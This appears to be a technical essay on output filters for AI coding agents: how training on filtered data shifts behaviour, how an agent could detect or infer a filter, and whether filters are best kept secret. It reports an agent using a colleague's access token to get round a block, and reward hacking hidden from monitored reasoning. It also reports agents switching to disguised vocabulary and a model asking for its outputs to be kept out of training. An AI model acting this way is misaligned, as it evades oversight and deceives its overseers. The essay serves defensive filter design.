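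The length-limit example shows that a behaviour can change even after the direct pressure on it is removed, though a length limit isn't a filter on harmful content. If deletions inside the project folder helped the coding agent finish tasks, training on the responses that passed the filter could make it more willing to delete in general. Deletions outside the folder might then increase too, even though none of them earned a reward.

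### Using the truncated likelihood

The developer can instead drop the blocked responses and correct the training objective for their absence. For each passed output x, the model's score is

log [ p(x) / (1 − α_p) ]

where α_p is the probability that the current model gives to outputs the filter would block. This is the truncated likelihood, and it measures only how well the model matches the relative frequencies of the permitted outputs.

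At the start, 1% of the coding agent's outputs are deletions outside the folder, 1% are deletions inside it, and 98% are everything else. After rescaling, the two permitted kinds of output have probabilities of 1.01% and 98.99%, which already match the passed data, so training has nothing to correct. A model that deleted outside the folder on 30% of tasks, with the same 1 to 98 ratio among its other outputs, would get the same score. The objective therefore neither raises nor lowers the rate of blocked deletions, for the same reason that an observer can't estimate α from a truncated record without knowing P.

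*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) applies this idea to tokens. It trains a "lens", a small tool that turns a model's internal states into predictions, to match the model's output. One version compares their predictions only on the model's k most probable tokens and rescales both distributions over those tokens, so it ignores the probability that either gives to other tokens. For the small model GPT-2, setting k to 256 cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, while the lens's divergence from the model's full output at the final layer rose only from 0.043 to 0.054.

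The correction is harder to calculate for whole responses, because α_p is a sum over every response the model could give. The developer can estimate it by sampling from the current model and running the filter on the results. If the current model produced all the training samples, it is simpler to leave the blocked responses in the training set and imitate everything, which has the same effect on average. Imitating the passed outputs lowers the probability of blocked ones, and imitating the blocked outputs raises it by the same amount.

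A developer training for another purpose, such as better coding style, might choose this treatment so that the filter's block rate remains a measure of what the agent tends to do. The agent would still need the filter afterwards. In a real network, however, all outputs share the same weights, so training on permitted outputs can indirectly change the blocked behaviour.

The table compares the treatments for the filter on deletions outside the folder. Its entries apply when all passed outputs earn the same reward and the average reward is positive.

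| Treatment of blocked responses | Pressure on the blocked behaviour | Unasked deletions after training, filter off | α after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Down | About 1% | Almost 0 |
| Drop them and imitate the rest | Down | 1.01% | 0 |
| Drop them and use the truncated likelihood | None directly | 2% | 1% |

### After the model has absorbed the filter

Once training has moved the agent to Q, its outputs look the same whether the filter is on or off. With α at zero, (1 − α)^n is 1 for any number of outputs, so neither the agent nor the developer can use them to tell whether the filter is on with better accuracy than guessing. This may be a good result, since the agent deletes fewer files, but nothing triggers the filter anymore, so this safeguard goes untested.

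Comparisons with older information, such as a reference sample from before the training, can now mislead. A model's description of itself can also be out of date, as Blandfort and Pawar found. If the coding agent still believed it deletes files on 2% of tasks, it could mistake its new rate of 1.01% for evidence of an active filter.

Absorption can also depend on context. Suppose the training data include filtered sessions from customers and unfiltered sessions from a test environment, and the two kinds have different system prompts. A model that imitates both would learn to delete on 1.01% of tasks with the customer prompt and 2% with the test prompt. Its weights would then contain information about where the filter had been active, even if the model could not describe that information.

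A model may also reason about its own training. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* gives examples from reinforcement learning in which a model considered how its actions might shape later models. In some, the model used its own behaviour to infer what training had rewarded. A coding agent that noticed it never deleted files outside the project folder could likewise guess that training had rewarded this, although a penalty or ordinary training examples could have produced the same habit. The OpenAI model also sometimes asked for an output to be excluded from training. If a developer granted such requests, the model would be helping to filter its own training data.

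### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used related terms. Solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions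 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

If those solution features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Use of the terminology fell much more, perhaps because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it mentioned.

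The penalty lowered the score of certain outputs but didn't remove them from the record, as a filter would. A filter could have produced the same rise in the silent share by selection alone if it had dropped 78% of the openly discussed shortcuts and kept the rest. But the record would then have contained about 69% fewer shortcuts, whereas Google's measure of shortcuts rose, so the model's behaviour must have changed.

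The closest equivalent would be a filter that reads the model's reasoning, with zero reward for any response it blocks. The model can then raise its score by stopping the behaviour or by no longer showing the signs that trigger the filter. In Google's run, the visible signs became rarer but the behaviour did not. One small run can't show how often this happens, but it does show that fewer visible signs after such training are not good evidence of less misbehaviour.

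Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this ability, which it treats as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor. Filtered outputs are model-generated data, so training on them may make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence, even if no penalty applies to the reasoning.

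### What to log and test

A developer who keeps only the responses that passed the filter can't later work out what training removed. The log should contain each blocked response, along with its task, filter version, and reward or advantage. It should also include attempts the software replaced by resampling and responses it dropped for other reasons, such as a length limit.

The developer should then compare block rates between checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different stages of training. Each checkpoint should run the same tasks with the same version of the filter, so that a change in either can't explain the result. The developer needs about 3,700 outputs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in α from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

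The block rate could fall for several reasons, and testing with the filter off can distinguish some of them. For the filter that blocks deletions outside the folder, the results could look like this.

| What happened between checkpoints | Block rate | Unasked deletions, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 2% |
| The agent absorbed the filter | 0% | 1.01% |
| The agent switched to deletions that the filter misses | 0% | 2% |
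| The filter stopped working | 0% | 2% |

The blocked responses in the log can separate the last two cases. If the filter no longer blocks responses that it blocked before, the fault is in the filter.

The test without the filter should use disposable copies of the files and run without access to outside systems. The filter can still score every action without stopping any, which gives the developer α and the unfiltered rate from the same run. The developer should count deletions by comparing the files before and after each task. The filter's labels and the agent's written account of its actions would miss any behaviour that had lost its visible signs, as the shortcuts did in Google's run. If 3,000 tasks produce no deletions outside the folder, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% on tasks of that kind.

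One set of runs should use system prompts and tools that match those in deployment, and a second set should use the prompts from the test environment, in case the agent has learned to behave differently in each. To find out whether the treatment of blocked responses changed the agent's behavior, the developer can train a second copy on the same data with the blocked responses left in, and give both copies the same test.

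## Choosing how a filter acts and what it discloses

After deciding what a filter should block, a developer must still choose what happens to a blocked output and whom to tell about it. A design that hides the filter from the model usually hides it from users and auditors too.

| Design | What the model could learn | What users and auditors could learn | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible block with a reason | That a filter exists, how often it blocks and, gradually, its rule | The same, and which blocks were mistakes | People can probe the filter, and an agent may look for another route |
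| Silent resampling | Only what the surviving outputs show | Almost nothing without a reference sample | Repeated attempts favour whatever the filter misses |
| Substitute text | Often nothing, though one odd passage can be strong evidence | Little, unless the product labels the text | The model and the user rely on a false record |
| Fallback to another model | That another model answered, if the conversation returns to the first | Which model answered, if the product announces the switch | Test scores mix two models |
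| Random blocking | The block rate if blocks are visible, but the rule only slowly | The same | Harmful outputs pass or harmless ones are lost |

### How much a visible block reveals

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. With α at 1%, a block carries 6.64 bits and a pass carries 0.0145 bits. The average per response is

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits

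An agent can't learn more than this about the rule from a pass-or-block mark, even if it reasons perfectly and can see what each blocked output contained. Over a session of 50 tasks, the limit is about 4 bits, enough to cut a list of equally likely rules to about a sixteenth of its length. Picking out one rule from a million takes 19.9 bits, so the agent would need at least 247 responses.

Silent resampling removes the blocks, which carry most of the information. For an agent that knows P, the limit falls to log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per response, which is about 0.7 bits per session.

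Giving a reason for each block raises the limit on how much the filter can disclose. If the developer chooses from a fixed list of eight reasons, each block can carry up to 3 more bits, which adds up to 0.03 bits per response on average. A free-text explanation has no useful limit, because one sentence can state the filter's whole rule.

The figure of 0.081 bits applies to an agent doing its ordinary work. A mark carries the most information when a pass and a block are equally likely: one full bit, or about twelve times as much. People who deliberately test borderline requests can get closer to that maximum, so a visible filter reveals more to them than to an agent that rarely triggers it.

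### How each design can fail

Telling an agent why it can't do something doesn't guarantee it will stop trying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to submit a code change. Mythos 5 received an error message saying that the tool it needed was blocked for security reasons. It then found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using the token was ethically questionable, and used it anyway. Developers who choose visible blocks should therefore also check what the agent does after it is blocked.

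Silent resampling can make a leaky filter much worse. Suppose that on one task the coding agent tries to delete files 90% of the time, and the filter misses 17% of deletions. If the software stops after a block, a deletion gets through in about 15% of runs. If it retries until something passes, the figure is about 60%, because most attempts are deletions and the filter may miss any of them. Allowing only one retry gives 27%. A developer who wants to resample should set a low limit on retries and stop visibly when the agent reaches it.

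Agents can also react badly to interruptions that nobody explains. In one case Anthropic found, several copies of Mythos 5 had accidentally started in the same workspace and were stopping one another's processes. Some wrongly assumed that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning, and switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". If a filter acts silently, an agent may therefore form a false belief about filters and act on it.

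When a filter substitutes text in an agent's output, the agent may unknowingly misreport its work. For example, if the filter replaces a delete command with one that moves the files to a recovery folder, the agent may tell the user that it has freed disk space when the files are still on the disk. Labelling the substitution would fix this, but it would also show the agent that its original command was blocked.

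Fallback still gives users an answer but complicates testing. When Fable 5 ran Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of its trials fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Averaging the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores, weighted by the fallback rate, would give about 86.9%. Fable 5's lower score could be due to chance, but switching models partway through a task may itself hurt performance, or the flagged tasks may have been harder.

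Outside evaluators had to decide how to score the switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate science questions when one evaluator counted Opus 4.8's answers, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. In *Fable and Mythos*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who thought that Opus 4.8 received Fable 5's reasoning in Claude Code without notice of the switch. If that is right, Opus 4.8 could treat another model's reasoning as its own.

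Random blocking hides the rule only slightly and makes the filter less accurate. If the coding agent's filter also blocked a random 1% of the agent's other, harmless outputs, the limit on what a visible mark reveals would fall only from 0.081 to 0.061 bits. Blocking a random half of deletions gives about the same limit but lets the other half through. It also makes retries more dangerous, because if each attempt at the same deletion has an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts passes 87.5% of the time. The developer can prevent this by applying the first decision to any repeat of the same command.

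### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

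The launch announcement described these safeguards but left out another, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure for training them or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would not be visible to the user and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective at such work, through one of these methods:

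- changing the prompt
- adding steering vectors, which push the model's internal states in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting the work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that technical enforcement would also affect those most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson later cited national security too, saying Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

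In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained why it had made the safeguards invisible. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a notice shows everyone what triggers the classifier, so the developer has to widen it to compensate, and it then catches more innocent requests.

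Criticism began within hours. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) argues that researchers could no longer tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate restriction. Users had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers by complaining about mistaken blocks, but they could not complain about blocks they never saw. Some safety researchers avoided Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier here as it had elsewhere.

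Other critics thought the restriction itself served Anthropic's commercial interests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a justification for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

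Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It announced that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that its API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It revised the system card on 11 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same division between a public version with added safeguards and a version with different safeguards.

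### Why a rate of 0.03% did not reassure users

An effect that is small on average can still be large for a few people. If the affected organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, 0.03% of all traffic would be at least 30% of theirs. Large organisations send more, so the true share could be lower.

Suppose Fable 5 gave a poor answer to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard always caused a poor answer when it affected a request. The safeguard would account for about 0.6% of poor answers across all users, but about 90% in an organisation where it affected 30% of requests. A user who received a poor answer could not tell which group they belonged to.

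Mowshowitz similarly argued that having users worry about 3% of queries because they suspect hidden interference is much worse than a visible switch in 0.3% of cases. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements, but Anthropic's 0.03% estimate left out the harm from this distrust.

Hidden safeguards are also worse for outside evaluation than visible ones. An evaluator who can find each switch between two models in a log can report separate scores for them. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, the evaluator would have had nothing to look for and could have mistaken lower scores on tests of AI development for a real weakness. An outside auditor also could not have compared Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, because only vetted partners had access to it.

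The hidden safeguards altered the model's behaviour, so for some requests they changed P itself rather than removing outputs from it. The limits on what a truncated record reveals therefore do not apply here. The 0.03% was a share of traffic, not a value of α, because the safeguards blocked no probability mass. As with edited text, a few altered responses might have given strong evidence to an observer who knew the original P.

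The public dispute was also about what users knew. Anthropic had consulted Claude models during development by giving them internal documentation about the safeguards and interviewing them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of distress, but the launched version did not increase signs of distress. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns about it.

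### What to tell the model

The case for keeping a filter secret from a model is strongest when the model might act against the developer's wishes. Such a model could use information about the filter as an outside attacker would, so the argument about probing applies to it too. Mythos 5's use of a colleague's token shows that a capable agent sometimes works around a restriction just to finish a task. An agent that knows about a filter may also be less careful. If telling the coding agent about a filter that catches half of unasked deletions raised its rate of such deletions from 2% to 3%, the rate that got through would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

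A secret filter is hardest to detect for someone who has never seen the unfiltered model. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader predicted that a state-backed laboratory would learn to recognise the degraded answers within hours. Another doubted that this would be easy for someone who had never seen the undegraded version. The identifiability results support the second reader, since an observer with no reference sample and no other knowledge of P can't tell a restricted model from a weaker one. A model that has kept notes on its past behaviour may have such a reference sample.

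The strongest argument for disclosure is that a model can't be honest about limits it doesn't know it has. After a silent substitution, for example, the coding agent would report deletions that never happened. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden safeguards steered Fable 5 in the opposite direction. Forethought proposes that developers promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, or publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployed system and not only the model.

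In the constitution, Anthropic also says that it will tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. It says that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios. Anthropic could keep a filter secret without breaking these commitments, since it decides what Claude needs to know, but denying that the filter exists would be hard to reconcile with them. When Anthropic invited Mythos 5 to edit the constitution, the model's most frequent change, made 77% of the time, was to add to Anthropic's obligations towards Claude.

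*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that Fable 5, when asked for its view, expressed more discomfort with silent degradation than with refusal, but called a narrow, publicly disclosed version of silent degradation defensible. This answer is weak evidence of a settled preference, because Fable 5 had searched the web first and probably read criticism of the policy.

The case for secrecy supports withholding a filter's exact thresholds and known gaps, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that the filter exists, especially if the model has read public documentation about it. A sensible default is to tell the model that a filter exists, what kind of action it covers and what happens after a block. The developer can put this in general instructions without marking each block, but an agent that must report its work accurately also needs to know when a block has changed the result.

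### Testing a filter against an informed model

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about the system except the key. Similarly, a filter should still work when the model and its users know that it exists.

The comparison with a cipher holds for a filter's existence but is less exact for its rule. A cipher's key can be random, and its owner can replace it at once, whereas a filter's rule has to follow what is harmful. An observer can therefore often guess much of the rule, such as "deletions outside the project folder", from the filter's purpose. But a filter also makes mistakes, and publishing a list of them would help people exploit them. Developers should treat known gaps as faults to repair, and may reasonably keep them private until they are fixed.

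Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity are a partial test of the principle, because Anthropic had announced them and users saw every switch. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a public contest against similar classifiers and about 2,000 private submissions against Fable 5 produced no universal way around them. The UK AI Security Institute got through with a single request after a few hours, and with longer agent tasks after two days. A filter that attackers know about can therefore resist most of them without stopping the most skilled.

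That resistance came with false positives. Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but many of the fallbacks that did occur affected legitimate work. The evidence of resistance comes from attacks by people, and a model trying to evade the filter might do better or worse.

A developer can measure how much a filter depends on secrecy by testing the agent with no information about the filter, with a notice that it exists, and with its full rule, and counting the harmful actions that take effect in each case. If more get through when the agent knows the rule, the developer has been relying on the agent's ignorance of it. The coding agent's filter could easily fail this test, because it would stop none of the agent's deletions if the agent moved them all inside the project folder.

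### A completed assessment of the coding agent

Suppose the developer uses silent resampling to block all unrequested deletions outside the project folder, and that such deletions occur only in clean-up tasks, which make up one task in ten. The other entries in the table are also invented, but each follows from a method or measurement described earlier.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Observations available | Up to 50 of the agent's own outputs per session. Notes from earlier sessions list only completed work, and the agent can't open the filter's logs. |
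| Blocked mass (α) | 1% on average, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.1% from 50,000 unfiltered test outputs. In clean-up tasks, α is 10%. |
| Knowledge of P | Imperfect. In a truncation test with sessions of 50 tasks, the agent scored 55%, where guessing gives 50% and the maximum is 69.7%. |
| Side information | Public documentation mentions a filter on destructive commands but not its rule. The agent sees no blocks and has no reference sample. |
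| Training exposure | None for this version. The developer plans to train the next one on filtered sessions. |
| Resulting bound | With 5% false alarms, no test could detect the filter in more than 8.5% of filtered sessions with five clean-up tasks, or 14% with ten. From 29 clean-up tasks, the bound rules nothing out. |
| Decision | Do not rely on the agent's ignorance. Extend the filter to every unasked deletion, and make its blocks visible. |

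The bound supports only the claim that the agent's outputs in an ordinary session are weak evidence of a filter. It doesn't show that the agent is unaware of the filter, because the agent may already know about it from the documentation. The bound also fails for customers who use the agent mainly for clean-up work, since they could reach 29 clean-up tasks in one session. The agent's poor score in the truncation test is somewhat reassuring, but better notes or a new model could raise it.

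Under the current rule, the agent could learn more if blocks were visible. In a session with five clean-up tasks, its outputs can carry at most 0.8 bits about the rule, and visible pass-or-block marks would raise that limit to 2.3 bits. But the only fact worth hiding is that the filter ignores deletions inside the project folder. Once the filter covers those too, α can rise to 2%, and the rule matches the developer's likely instruction to the agent anyway, which is to ask before deleting files.

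The new filter should stop the command, return a short reason from a fixed list, and let the agent ask the user for permission. The user should see the same reason, and auditors should have access to the log of blocked commands. The developer can keep the classifier's thresholds and known errors private while fixing them.

Before release, the developer should check whether telling the agent about the filter makes it less careful. About 3,000 tasks with a notice and 3,000 without one would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attempted deletions from 2% to 3%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the rate does rise, the developer should compare how many deletions get through under the old and new designs, since the wider filter could still let fewer through. The developer should repeat the assessment if the agent begins to count deletions in its notes, if customers give it more clean-up work,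 or when the next version has been trained on filtered sessions.
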